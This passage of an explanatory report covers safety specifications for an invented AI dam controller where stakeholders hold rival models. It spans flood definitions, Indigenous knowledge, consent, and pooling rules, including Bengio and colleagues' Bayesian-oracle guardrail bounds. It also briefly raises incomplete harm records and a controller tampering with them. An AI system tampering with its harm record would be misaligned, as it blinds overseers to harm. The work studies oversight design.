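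Managers chose four stocks, partly because the data could not yet separate two populations that mix in the southern Gulf of Maine. Fishing groups opposed the plan, which also cut the total catch limit by 43%, according to SeafoodSource's *NEFMC approves, resubmits controversial cod plan*. The federal government accepted the four-stock division as the best available science, but rejected the first version of the plan because it lacked reference points and management measures for the new stocks. The revised plan sets separate limits for 2026, from 34 tonnes in southern New England to 436 in the western Gulf of Maine. NOAA Fisheries still divides the quota using catch histories for the two old stocks. It also stopped groups of fishers from carrying over unused 2025 cod quota, because a tonne of the old "Gulf of Maine cod" has no exact equivalent in the new stocks.

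The deepest conflicts arise when one group holds something to be real or sacred and another will not model it. Wilson and Inkster write in *Respecting water* that Indigenous peoples often view water as a living entity or a relative to whom they have a sacred responsibility, while settler societies view it as a resource to own and manage. An engineer can add a variable for water quality, but it is much less clear what variable could represent a responsibility to water as a relative.

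### Two definitions of a flood

In the invented dam example, residents and farmers disagree about both which variable defines a flood and what threshold it must reach. Residents call it a flood when water in the street reaches 10 cm, while farmers call it a flood when their fields stay under water for more than 48 hours. In the operator's model, the proposed policy gives a 0.2% yearly chance of the first event and a 6% yearly chance of the second. If the specification limits the chance of "flooding" to 1% a year without defining the word, the policy meets the limit under the residents' definition and exceeds it under the farmers'.

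Combining the definitions doesn't help. If "flood" means that at least one of the events happens, its yearly chance is between 6% and 6.2%, and the policy fails a limit the town chose with streets in mind. If it means that both happen, the chance is at most 0.2%, and the policy passes even though the fields flood about one year in 17.

The repair is to write two predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of each simulated year:

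- StreetFlood: water in the street reaches 10 cm at some point in the year.
- FieldFlood: a field stays under water for more than 48 hours without a break.

Each predicate gets its own limit. Suppose the council keeps 1% for StreetFlood and, after hearing the farmers, sets 5% for FieldFlood. The proposed policy now clearly fails, so the developers try releasing water faster after storms. This raises the river's peak in the town but lets it fall sooner, so the fields can drain.

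| Release after a storm | StreetFlood | FieldFlood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (proposed policy) | 0.2% | 6% | Fails on fields |
| Faster | 0.8% | 3% | Passes both |
| Fastest | 1.5% | 2% | Fails on the street |

This solution makes the residents' chance of a flood four times as high, though still within the limit. If the council had set 2% for the fields, none of the three policies would pass, and the controller would have to keep the reservoir lower and store less water. The operator's model also has to track water on the fields hour by hour, which a model built to protect the town might not do. The list of predicates can also grow, and ten separate yearly limits of 1% together allow up to a 10% chance that at least one of the ten harms occurs in a year.

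All these figures come from the operator's model, which still omits the culvert. Separate predicates for the different meanings of "flooding" keep people from misunderstanding each other, but they don't resolve the factual dispute.

### Working with several vocabularies

The easiest remedy is a shared glossary, even a small one that just gives the two events different names. This works as long as nobody minds which event gets which name. If insurance or compensation depends on the word "flood", people will mind, and the group with the most authority will probably keep the word for its own use.

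Modellers can instead leave the definition open as a parameter, as the team in Sterling and colleagues' example did with depth. A general predicate such as flood(place, depth, duration) would cover both the street and the fields. The verifier still needs definite values, but it can use the lowest depth that anyone calls a flood. Water that reaches 10 cm has also reached 5 cm, so a bound proved for the lowest depth also holds for everyone with a higher threshold, although the policy has to be more cautious to meet it. Parameters can't make up for a variable that the model lacks, so choosing a depth and a duration won't help a household whose complaint is sewage in the water.

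Sterling and colleagues also recommend using models as "boundary objects", a term the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced in 1989 for things that several groups share but use in their own ways. Farmers, engineers and anglers might use a map of the valley like this. The choice of object affects what people can discuss. Sterling and colleagues report that in the dispute over the Thai national park, an early attempt failed when modellers concentrated on drawing the park's boundary with a spatial model. Role-playing games and agent-based models later shifted the talks to who could use which resources, and to land that served several purposes.

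Boundary objects are useful partly because they are vague, but a verifier needs exact definitions. Farmers and residents could discuss the same shaded area of a map without realising that they mean different floods. The modellers should ask each group what the shading means before turning it into a predicate.

Groups can also keep separate models and agree only on what to measure. The farmers' model of drains and the residents' model of debris could each forecast how deep the water will be at a gauge on the town bridge in the next heavy storm. Neither group has to accept the other's categories, and a bad forecast counts against a model regardless of who built it. But the comparison leaves out anything that no instrument records, and two models that forecast the same depth can still give different predictions of who gets hurt.

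The most ambitious remedy is formal translation. The building industry has a similar problem with several formal vocabularies for the same buildings. *A Categorical Approach to Semantic Interoperability across Building Lifecycle* (2026) expresses simplified versions of three of them in logic and translates between them using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. If programmers wrote a two-way translator for each pair, ten vocabularies would need 45. With the categorical method, the number of mappings grows in proportion to the number of vocabularies, and the result doesn't depend on the route a translation takes. So far, the method has only proof-of-concept implementations.

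No translation can add information the original lacks. A program with the hourly depth everywhere can work out both StreetFlood and FieldFlood, but it can't work out how long the fields were wet from a list of nights when the street flooded. Much of the difficulty also arises before anyone has a formal vocabulary to translate. In *A conceptual investigation of the ontological commensurability of spatial data infrastructures*, Saab discusses shared map data for the Amazon and argues that the flexible schemas people think with differ markedly from formal ontologies.

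### CatColab and the planned "meta-ontology"

CatColab is a web program in which several people can build a formal model together. Its developer is the Topos Institute, which does research in category theory. In *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025), the institute described the program as an early alpha version. The institute planned to let users import existing models and fuse them, write specifications and get help verifying designs.

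In CatColab, a "theory" sets out what kinds of things and relations a model may contain. One theory might allow factors joined by plus and minus arrows, and the residents' diagram of the culvert would be a model in that theory. An "analysis" turns a model into a runnable program. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) describes work to connect CatColab to a physics simulator. The test case has one equation for surface water and another for plants, and the user joins them by declaring that both use the same water and plant variables. The mathematics for this kind of document is unfinished, so CatColab stores the equations without checking that their parts fit together.

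In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann describes the broader aim of ARIA's programme, which is to find a "meta-ontology", a common foundation on which people could express and combine many modelling languages, such as differential equations and probabilistic graphs. It should also accommodate uncertainty with or without probabilities. A model of the dam could then contain both the residents' 25% chance of a blockage and an assumption from anglers, without a probability, that people may be on the banks at any time. The planned database would let people develop separate versions of a model and merge them later. If the versions conflicted, it would report which constraint the merger violated.

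Such tools could catch some conflicts of meaning, but not differences that nobody had written down. If residents and farmers had each written down a definition of the symbol "flood", the software could find a case where the street is wet and the fields are dry, and report that the definitions contradict each other.

For example, suppose residents count the culvert as blocked when debris noticeably slows the water, which happens in 25% of heavy storms. The council's records count it as blocked only when the pipe is completely closed, which happens in 5%. The estimate that the street floods in 77% of storms with a blockage uses the residents' meaning. Both groups have a yes-or-no variable called "blocked" for the same culvert, so the software would let a modeller glue them together. With the council's 5% in the residents' model, the yearly chance of a street flood is

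0.2 × (0.05 × 0.77 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0096,

or 0.96%. The policy would pass the 1% limit, although the correct result from the residents' model is 4%. The modellers could avoid this mistake by showing both groups the same ten photographs of the culvert and asking which ones show a blockage.

Interoperable syntax ensures that models fit together formally, but people still have to check that terms mean the same thing in each model. On its page *Work*, the Topos Institute describes disagreement between perspectives as inevitable and warns that technology can't replace some of what people must do themselves.

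Software can at least keep a record of disagreements that people don't resolve. Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed a version-control system that would track which stakeholders had reviewed each part of a model, where they deferred to each other and where they agreed to disagree. Dalrymple now considers that draft largely outdated, but the idea is useful for any jointly built model. Part of the record for the dam might look like this:

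| Question | Positions | Status | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a flood? | Residents: 10 cm in the street. Farmers: fields wet for over 48 hours | Both stand | Two predicates, two limits |
| What is a blockage? | Residents: debris slows the water. Council: pipe fully closed | Council defers to residents | Model uses 25% |
| Does the river have interests of its own? | Some families: yes. Operator: no | Agree to disagree | No variable, but a rule protects the places the families name |

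The last line also tells later modellers that the missing variable was a choice and not an oversight.

### Partly overlapping ontologies

Ludwig's work helps explain why people can combine their knowledge easily in some cases but not in others. Tzeltal Maya people in Mexico and Western zoologists use different names for jaguars (*Balam* and *Panthera onca*) but mean the same animal, because jaguars share a large cluster of properties, from their bones to how they hunt. A Tzeltal hunter may know the smell of jaguar droppings, and a zoologist may know the animal's genetics. Each can add the other's facts to a category they already have.

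The Tzeltal also recognise a kind of mushroom called *Tsa' wakax*. It is usually small, brownish and inedible, and people find it on grassland between June and October. These properties go together in the highlands of Chiapas but probably not in, say, the Appalachian Mountains, so Western biology has no matching category. A biologist who wants to use this knowledge has to adopt the category first. Ludwig says such differences arise because people with different goals attend to different properties, and people in different places encounter different regularities.

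Ludwig therefore rejects both the hope that all knowledge will fit into one scheme and the idea that cultures are sealed off from one another. A category is justified if it works for its users' purposes where they use it. Ludwig and El-Hani (2020), in *Philosophy of Ethnobiology*, develop this into a general model of "partial overlaps" between knowledge systems.

This position suits environment models because a model of one valley only has to be accurate there. If residents distinguish "leaf floods" from "snow floods", and the two behave differently, the modellers can adopt the distinction even if no hydrologist uses it. It could mislead them if they reused the model for another dam.

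Some research on water takes a more radical view. In *Multiple ontologies of water*, Yates, Harris and Wilson (2017) ask what would follow for governance if the question "What is water?" really had several answers. They propose "ontological conjunctures", in which people keep up a dialogue across different understandings of water, rather than a single description that combines them. Their examples from British Columbia are *siwlkw*, a Syilx (Okanagan) understanding of water, and *En'owkin*, a Syilx practice of deliberation.

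Ludwig's account works best for categories based on properties that outsiders could also learn to observe, which may be why it suits mushrooms better than water understood as a relative. Yates and colleagues' approach can accommodate water as a relative but is harder to connect to a verifier, which needs one definite description for each proof. Modellers don't have to decide what water is, but if nobody raises the question, the specification will follow the view of whoever writes the code.

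### What formalising can distort

Some critics object to any attempt to turn Indigenous or local knowledge into model inputs. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, whom Ludwig quotes, argued that projects to "integrate" such knowledge treat it as a new form of data for scientists and resource managers to act on, and so leave existing power relations in place. In Chiapas, critics accused a project that collected Maya knowledge of medicinal plants of reshaping Maya culture to suit what outsiders wanted to consume. In *Navigating intercultural relations in transdisciplinary practice*, Ludwig, Renck and El-Hani (2021) call the general danger "knowledge mining", in which dominant groups recognise marginalised knowledge only where it is convenient for them.

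Formalising what a group says can also change its meaning. Suppose a family near the invented dam considers a pool in the river sacred and insists that the controller must never empty it. If a modeller enters this as a cost of £50,000 each time the pool runs dry, the controller will empty it whenever the water is worth more than that. A strict rule against emptying the pool is closer to what the family asked for, but the modeller still has to define "empty" as a depth, and the rule represents the family's duty to the pool only as a condition on the water level.

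Leaving such knowledge out is also a problem because, as Sterling and colleagues warn, it then has little or no chance of informing the decision. Ludwig argues for "ontological self-determination", meaning that communities should not have to restate their knowledge in scientific categories before others will work with them. Ludwig draws on the philosopher Kyle Whyte, who distinguishes the value of Indigenous knowledge as extra data for scientists from its value to Indigenous peoples in planning their own future. A developer who consults the family only about water depths gets the data but doesn't help the family with its own plans.

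Sterling and colleagues add that people should not use one knowledge system to validate or invalidate another. Modellers can't follow this advice completely, because someone has to test any claim that affects the safety bound. But they can separate forecasts from obligations. If the family warns against releases on certain days because of both a ceremony and dangerous currents, reviewers can measure the currents but have no reason to test the ceremony. The specification can rule out releases on those days even if the currents turn out to be harmless.

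### Refusing to be modelled

Some people will decline to take part. International human rights standards require organisers to get people's free, prior and informed consent, which includes the right to say no before the work begins. A community that declines may still be willing to share its knowledge in private, or it may object to any model of its land, or reject the AI system itself. Each case calls for a different response, so the organiser should ask exactly what the community is refusing.

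Private knowledge is the easiest to accommodate. Researchers working in the Pacific often ask participants who may see what they contribute, and participants may limit it to the modellers, other fishers or the community. Such limits conflict with publishing every assumption behind a safety bound. Ammann's thesis points to a partial solution in proof certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. The family could keep the location of its pool secret while others checked that the controller leaves the pool alone. Outsiders still couldn't check that the model had the pool in the right place, so the family would need a modeller it trusted. Someone who watched the gates for long enough might also guess the location.

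If a community downstream refuses to let anyone model its land, the developers shouldn't leave the area blank, because the verifier would then treat any harm there as impossible. Nor should they fill the gap with satellite images of where people fish, which would override the refusal. They can instead limit what the controller sends across the boundary. Ammann suggests specifications that bound the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing, and the developers could apply the same comparison to the river's flow. Let q(t) be the flow into the community's land in hour t under the controller, and q₀(t) the flow without it. The specification could then require

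P( |q(t) − q₀(t)| ≤ δ in every hour of the year ) ≥ 99%,

where δ is the largest change allowed.

If δ is very small and the controller affects the land only through the river's flow, it can do little there that wouldn't have happened anyway. The community doesn't have to explain what it does on the land or what it holds sacred. But a small rise could still cover a crossing the modellers don't know about, and a δ of zero would leave the controller almost nothing to do. The developers would need similar limits on anything else the gates change, such as water temperature.

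People may also dispute what "doing nothing" means. If q₀ is the flow under the operator's present routine, the rule doesn't count the harm the dam already causes. A community that never agreed to the dam might want to compare the controller with a free-flowing river instead. Modellers have no authority to settle that question, which belongs in court or in negotiations between the community and the government.

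If no useful policy meets the limit, the operator may have to keep running the gates without the AI system. If a useful policy does meet it, the community should still be able to report harm and demand a halt without first agreeing to be modelled.

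## Combining rival models into one safety bound

Suppose the operator, the farmers and the residents now agree on what counts as a street flood, but their models still give it yearly chances of 0.2%, 0.6% and 4%, respectively, under the proposed policy. A verifier can check each model separately, but the town must make one decision about the controller, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the results. With these numbers, whether the policy passes depends on which reasonable rule they choose.

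### Six models of Baltic herring

Fisheries researchers have tried pooling the models of people who disagree. Herring in the central Baltic Sea were growing poorly and the stock was shrinking. Röckmann and colleagues note that the well-founded explanations could lead to opposite advice, such as more fishing or less. An EU project called JAKFISH used the dispute to test whether six people's explanations could be combined in one model. The six were two researchers from Sweden, a fisheries manager from Estonia, an Estonian member of parliament who represented an environmental group, a representative of Finnish fishers, and a Polish fisherman who chaired a regional organisation (Pastoors, Ulrich and colleagues, 2012, *Judgement and Knowledge in Fisheries involving Stakeholders*).

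Each of them built a model separately between February and June 2009, with an interviewer's help. They first named the factors they thought affected the herring's growth, its natural mortality and the survival of its eggs, and expressed the strength of each effect in probabilities. They then described the management problem more broadly. Kuikka, Mäntyniemi and Haapasaari found in *Baltic Herring Fisheries Management* (2012) that the scientists concentrated on biology in this second task, while the fisher, the manager and the environmental representative included markets and the fishing industry.

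The interviews took four to six hours each, with two to four of those hours spent on the three biological quantities. Towards the end, some people were clearly tired, especially of judging how uncertain they were about the strength of an effect. Röckmann and colleagues recommend several shorter sessions for researchers who want more detail.

Participants supplied the variables in the pooled model and the relations between them, but the analyst decided most of the rest. Some participants dictated their diagrams, while others preferred to talk, so the interviewer drew a diagram for them and described it back. To keep the calculation manageable, the team expressed everyone's views as a mixture of normal distributions. This left less room for relations that don't follow a straight line even after a simple transformation. For example, a culvert that does no harm until it blocks would be hard to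 represent.

The team then pooled the six models by Bayesian model averaging. Each model starts with a weight, and the analysts multiply it by the probability that the model gave to the observed data. They rescale the results so that the weights add up to 1:

wᵢ = vᵢ × Lᵢ / Σⱼ (vⱼ × Lⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the starting weight of model i, and Lᵢ is the probability that model gave to the data. The pooled probability of an event is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the new weights. In *Incorporating stakeholders' knowledge to stock assessment*, Mäntyniemi, Haapasaari and colleagues used data from the international body that advises on Baltic catches, so the fisherman's view could outweigh a scientist's if it fitted those data better.

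All six participants met in Helsinki in November 2010 to discuss the result. They disagreed about what drives the herring stock, but Röckmann and colleagues concluded that people who disagree about causes can still agree about what to do. However, some of the agreement came from what the team had left out of the model. The team had modelled the participants' disagreements about biology but not about how to interpret the fishery data, which was the main reason the pooled model's advice hardly changed when the participants' knowledge was added. The participants' feedback made it clear that including their disagreements about the data would have pushed their views on management further apart.

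A study of Baltic salmon supports the idea more clearly. *Experiences in applying Bayesian integrative models in interdisciplinary modeling*, by Kuikka, Haapasaari and colleagues, describes a decision model in which the ranking of management options depended on how fishers would react to the rules. Uncertainty about the environment did not affect the ranking, so settling disagreements about the environment would not have changed the choice.

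The herring participants saw benefits in the method but also had misgivings. They thought it was subjective, slow and complicated, and worried that six people were too few and that too many factors would add noise. They also felt that some of them lacked knowledge or needed time to prepare. Röckmann and colleagues attribute some of these misgivings to misunderstandings of Bayesian statistics, which treats every probability as a degree of belief. But the participants also pointed out that the historical catch data might be wrong by an unknown amount. This objection is serious because errors in the data can give the most weight to the wrong model.

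According to Stockholm University's *Where have all the herring gone?*, scientists later roughly halved their estimate of the number of Baltic herring born in 2014, partly because they had overestimated how much herring the cod ate. Natural mortality, which includes being eaten by cod, was one of the three quantities in the interviews. If analysts weight models by how well they match figures that already contain such a mistake, they shift influence from participants who have noticed the mistake to those who share it.

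The method has not spread easily. Haapasaari, Mäntyniemi and Kuikka (2013), in *Involving stakeholders in building integrated fisheries models using Bayesian methods*, judged the averaging too complex for wider participatory use without further development. JAKFISH's *Final Report Summary* adds that participants' appreciation of the outcome was relatively low, and that the work took a lot of scientific time and skill. Two other case studies in the project used a less demanding method. Where stakeholders and scientists disagreed about the stock, the modellers widened the ranges of the biological quantities in a standard model, which led to lower target catches. At the dam, widening the ranges in the operator's model would make the controller more cautious about rain, but the model would still omit the culvert.

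### Averaging, the worst model and a threshold

Suppose the reviewers of the invented dam give the operator's model a weight of 0.6, the farmers' 0.3 and the residents' 0.1. The average is

0.6 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.70%,

and the policy passes the 1% limit. With equal weights the average would be 1.6%, and it would fail. To find the turning point, let w be the residents' weight and let the operator and the farmers share the rest two to one. Their joint estimate is then 0.33%, and the average reaches the limit when

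0.33% × (1 − w) + 4% × w = 1%,

which gives a w of about 18%. The decision therefore depends on whether the reviewers think the residents have a one-in-ten or a one-in-five chance of being right, and few reviewers could defend so fine a distinction.

If the weights are sound, 0.70% is the right figure for betting on next year's flood, but it isn't an upper limit on the real risk. It combines a 90% chance that the risk is 0.6% or less with a 10% chance that it is 4%, which would mean the same few streets flood about once in 25 years. If a developer reports 0.70% as a safety bound, that promise to those households holds only if the residents are wrong.

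Using the model that predicts the highest risk avoids this problem. The bound becomes 4%, the policy fails, and nobody has to agree on weights. If any one of the three models is right, the true risk is no higher than the bound. But a model can set the bound however little evidence supports it.

A threshold rule is a compromise between the two. The reviewers keep every model whose weight is at least a fraction a of the largest weight, and take the worst of those.

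| Rule | Models that count | Bound or estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | All three | 0.70% | Passes |
| Average, equal weights | All three | 1.6% | Fails |
| Worst model | All three | 4% | Fails |
| Threshold, a = 0.1 | All with a weight of 0.06 or more (all three) | 4% | Fails |
| Threshold, a = 0.2 | All with a weight of 0.12 or more (operator, farmers) | 0.6% | Passes |

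The result changes at a = 1/6. Nothing about the river makes 0.1 a better choice than 0.2, so a developer who chose the value of a after seeing this table could get either result. The reviewers should set a before anyone runs the models.

They should also decide in advance what counts as one model. Suppose the residents split their model into three versions, one each for leaves, branches and rubbish blocking the culvert, and divide its weight equally. Each version then has a weight of 0.033, which is below even the 0.06 cut-off, so the policy passes because the residents were more specific. Splitting the model would not change the 0.70% average if each version still gave 4%.

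### How the weights change with data

The reviewers' initial weights can be updated as the policy runs. Suppose it runs for ten years without a street flood. The operator's model gave this a probability of 98%, the farmers' 94% and the residents' 66%, so the residents' weight falls from 10% to 7% and the average to 0.59%. A flood in the first year would instead raise their weight to 57% and the average to 2.5%, which is high enough to stop the policy, but only after the street has flooded.

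Data on blockages would settle the matter sooner. The operator's model leaves out the culvert, so it has no blockage prediction to test. The reviewers could ask the operator and the farmers to add a figure, say one blockage in 1,000 heavy storms, which would leave their flood estimates almost unchanged. The residents' weight would then rise from 10% to 97% if the culvert blocked in the next heavy storm, and fall only to 8% if it stayed clear. The test needs a new storm because the residents took their 25% estimate from the existing log, and testing their model against that log would count the same evidence twice.

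In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for rules that drop unlikely models as data come in. They introduce the problem with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority can outvote the one who is right. Acting on the most pessimistic forecast is safe but ignores how plausible each theory is, so Bengio and colleagues look for it only among theories that are still plausible.

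Their method ranks the models from the highest current weight to the lowest. It keeps the model in place n if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The bound is the highest probability of harm in any model that remains. If

α < δ × (the starting weight of the true model),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model stays in the set at all times, and the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound.

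The proof uses the fact that if a model is true, the chance that its Bayesian weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The sum in brackets can't exceed 1, so a model whose weight stays above α always remains in the set.

The threshold rule compares each model's weight with the largest single weight (0.6 here), whereas Bengio and colleagues compare it with the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The residents' model ranks last, so the combined weight is 1. It therefore stays in the set only up to an α of 0.1, but would stay up to 0.167 under the threshold rule.

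The more important difference is that the theorem shows how small α has to be. Nobody knows which of the three models is true, so the reviewers have to allow for the one with the smallest starting weight, which is the residents' model at 0.1. To be 95% sure of keeping that model if it is true, they need an α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. At an α of 0.1, the model starts in the set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will stay there.

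With a threshold of α = 0.1, the reviewers would drop the residents' model after 14 years of records without a flood, even though there is a 56% chance of 14 such years in a row if the residents are right. With α just under 0.005, they would drop it only after more than 80 flood-free years. If the residents are wrong, the bound would stay at 4% all that time unless the reviewers collected better data than flood records.

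Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound that needs no cut-off. It is the largest product of any model's weight and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the true model's starting weight. At the dam, the largest product comes from the residents' model, 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%. Dividing this by 0.005 gives a bound of 80%, which is correct but too high to be useful. As they point out, this bound can exceed 100%.

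The test of these rules used a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. An agent learned about the arms by playing up to 25 times, while a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk was above a limit. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. At large values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of the arms that actually had a 50% chance of exploding.

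Even a guardrail given the true risks did badly when the limit was 10% per play, because 25 plays at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. A dam controller that acts every hour would need a far stricter limit.

Overcaution is first on Bengio and colleagues' list of open problems. They also don't yet know how to calculate the weights efficiently for realistic models, or how to allow for errors when a neural network estimates them. Calculating the weights is easy with three models of one river, and the hard part is setting the starting weights.

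### Combining parts of different models

Each rule so far treats a model as a whole, but the farmers know about fields and the residents know about a culvert, and both could be right. We can instead split the yearly chance of a flood into how often the river reaches a dangerous flow and how often the street floods when it does. The invented figures below match the three models.

| Model | Years with a dangerous flow | Chance of a street flood in such a year | Yearly chance of a street flood |
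|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Farmers' | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Residents' | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Farmers' flow with residents' culvert | 60% | 20% | 12% |

If both groups are right, the risk is 12%, three times as high as in the worst of the three models. That may be too high, because the farmers' extra dangerous flows come from smaller storms, which might carry less debris. But the reviewers can't rule out the 12% figure by looking only at whole models.

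Averaging has the same gap. If the reviewers give the farmers' claim a 30% chance of being right and the residents' claim a 10% chance, and treat the claims as independent, the average rises from 0.70% to 0.93%, and the policy still passes, but only narrowly.

A robust Markov decision process covers such combinations automatically. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state. The robust version replaces each list of probabilities with a set of lists, containing every one that some group holds possible. Let V_t(s) be the lowest probability of a flood that the controller can guarantee from state s at hour t. Then

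V_t(s) = min over a of [ max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V_{t+1}(s′) ],

where a is an action, P(s, a) is the set of lists for that state and action, and the sum runs over all the next states s′. V is 1 once the street has flooded, and 0 if the year ends without a flood. The verifier starts at the end of the year and works backwards. For each action it finds the most dangerous probabilities that any group holds possible, and then it picks the action for which this worst result is lowest. To check a policy that the developers have already chosen, the verifier leaves out the minimum and uses the policy's own actions.

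The result over-approximates all the groups' models. If, in every state, the real probabilities are among those that some group put forward, the real risk can't be higher than V. The sets have to be wide enough to meet this condition, but people usually give ranges that are too narrow.

The recursion can be too cautious because it uses the worst probabilities at each step separately, even when no single consistent model of the river would include them all. Suppose both groups expect one surge of meltwater a year, with a 0.6% chance of flooding, but the farmers expect it in March and the residents in April. If the state doesn't record whether the surge has already happened, the recursion allows one in each month. The bound then comes to 1.2%, and the policy fails because of a second surge that neither group thinks possible.

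The modellers can prevent this by adding "snow already melted" to the state. Recording more of the past in the state leaves fewer impossible combinations, but the number of states grows quickly. The modellers can instead require a single group's model to hold for the whole year. This removes the impossible combinations, but it also removes the combination in which the farmers and the residents are both right. It also makes the best policy much harder to find, because the controller needs one policy that works in every model without knowing which is true.

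The choice affects which policies are accepted. In the residents' model, a controller that lowers the reservoir before each forecast storm reduces the yearly chance of flooding to 0.9%. Suppose the chance is no higher in the other two models. All three groups could then accept the policy without settling their argument about causes, as the herring study suggests people can. But if the river reaches a dangerous flow in 60% of years and the culvert behaves as the residents say, the chance of flooding under the same policy is 2.7%, and the groups would have agreed on an unsafe policy because nobody had combined their claims.

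### When every model leaves out the same thing

A policy can pass in every group's model, including the combinations, and still be unsafe if none of these models is adequate. In all three models of the dam, the gates always move when the controller signals them to. Suppose the gates actually jam in one heavy storm in 20, and the street floods whenever they do. The cautious policy's yearly chance of flooding is then 1.9% instead of 0.9%, even if the residents are right about everything else. Adding participants won't help if none of them has seen the gates jam, and the operator's maintenance crew may be the only people who have.

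Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds need the true model to have a starting weight above zero. If the true model isn't in the set, collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. When observations are independent, the weights concentrate on the model or models statistically closest to the truth. A model can come closest because it predicts the river's level very well on ordinary days, and still be wrong about the one night when the gates jam.

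The record of harm can also be incomplete. One model might describe when the street floods, and another when someone reports a flood. The two fit the data equally well as long as every flood is reported. If the reports stop, the data favour the second model, in which the street looks safer. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will very probably keep both models in the set until the recording fails. A controller that also treats tampering with the record as harm could then try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

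Shared omissions are more likely when the models have a common origin. The six herring models came from different people, but scientists had fixed a core structure around the growth of the fish, and the analysts used the same kind of distribution for everyone. The three dam models would overlap even more if the farmers and the residents had each added one feature to a copy of the operator's program. Three groups working with the same language model could inherit the same gap from it. One remedy is to have at least one group start from a blank sheet. (Whether pooled models are more accurate than individual ones is a separate question.)

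A margin below the limit can absorb small errors. Stockholm University's *Adapt herring fisheries to scientific uncertainty* recommends a larger buffer in all Baltic catch limits, and for central Baltic herring a limit 50% below the level the scientific estimates would otherwise suggest. A similar margin at the dam would mean aiming for 0.5% instead of 1%. The farmers' figure of 0.6% would then have failed, but the operator's original estimate of 0.2% would still have passed, even though the residents' figure is twenty times higher.

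### Stopping an extreme model from becoming a veto

Under the worst-model rule, one group can block any policy. A group that wants the controller removed only has to submit a model in which the street floods every year whatever the gates do. Under the robust recursion, a group can do the same with one extreme entry in one state. When no policy can pass, the operator may give up on the groups' models and go back to its own.

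Data can quickly discredit some extreme models. If a model gives a 50% chance of flooding each year, ten years without a flood reduce its weight by a factor of about 1,000. Claims about rarer events are much harder to refute. Suppose a group says that each year there is a 2% chance the controller will cause the dam to fail. That exceeds the 1% limit, but even if the claim were true, there would be an 82% chance of ten years without a failure. The claims most useful as a veto are therefore the ones that experience can't test, and outsiders can't distinguish a claim made only to block the controller from a real warning about a rare disaster.

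Reviewers can separate the two to some extent by asking for the steps that lead to the predicted harm. The residents can say what blocks the culvert, where the debris comes from and how high the water rises behind it, and an inspector can check each of these without waiting for a flood. A group that predicts dam failure should be able to say which part would fail and what change in the gates' movements would cause it. If it can't, the reviewers might give the model a low weight for now and look for evidence, since people sometimes notice a danger before they can explain it. They should ask the operator for the same detail, because "the culvert never matters" is also an extreme claim, and averaging can hide that when the operator's model has a large weight.

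It also helps to judge each claim in a model separately. If the residents are right about the culvert but give an absurd figure for rainfall, the reviewers can keep the claim about the culvert and replace the rainfall figure with measurements. If they had to accept or reject the whole model, they would either lose the correct claim or base the result on the absurd figure.

An objection can also have a time limit. The operator might run the cautious policy for two years while an engineer investigates the claim about the dam, then drop the claim if the engineer finds nothing to support it. This way, only a supported model has a lasting effect. The group should be able to reopen the question if something new turns up.

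A group may use its veto because it doesn't want an AI system to run the dam at all, rather than over a concern about the river. That is a legitimate position to put to the council, but if people can only be heard by proposing a hazard, those who hold this position will express it by proposing hazards.

Whatever rule the reviewers choose, they should publish each model's result next to the pooled figure. A council that sees only 0.70% can't tell that one model gave 4%, or that the whole disagreement is about one culvert. Managers may resist publishing the separate results. Kuikka and colleagues found in the salmon work that managers commonly prefer a single number, because they think a distribution gives stakeholders too much freedom.

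Once the council knows this, it may not need a pooling rule, because it can make blockages rarer. If a larger pipe or regular clearing kept blockages below about 5% of heavy storms, the original policy would stay within the limit in all three models. If the farmers are also right about the fields, blockages would have to fall below about 0.9%. A larger pipe might achieve that, and the groups could support paying for it without agreeing on how often the old one blocked.

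## How accurate models built by non-experts are

No pooling rule can make up for poor models, so it matters how accurate the models built by farmers, anglers or residents are. Researchers have tested this mainly in fisheries, where measurements are often scarce and many people spend their days on the water. The results are encouraging for typical behaviour, such as how fish respond to heavier fishing, but they provide very little evidence about whether a model leaves out a dangerous event, which matters more for a safety bound.

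### Pooled maps of pike and striped bass

The most direct test concerns northern pike in Lower Saxony, Germany, where angling clubs manage many of their own waters. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) collected fuzzy cognitive maps of what affects pike from 135 anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers. Each person worked alone with a standard set of factors, such as spawning grounds and angling pressure, and could add others on blank cards. Seventeen fishery scientists also drew maps, which the researchers averaged to use as a benchmark.

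They pooled the other 218 maps by averaging each arrow's weight within each of the three groups and then taking the median of the three averages. Of the strong arrows (those with a weight of at least 0.33) in either the pooled map or the scientists' map, about 70% were in both. This overlap was between 53% and 63% for the separate groups' maps and about 30% for a map pooled from random ones. The pooled map also came closest to the scientists' map in 10,000 simulations in which the researchers changed randomly chosen factors.

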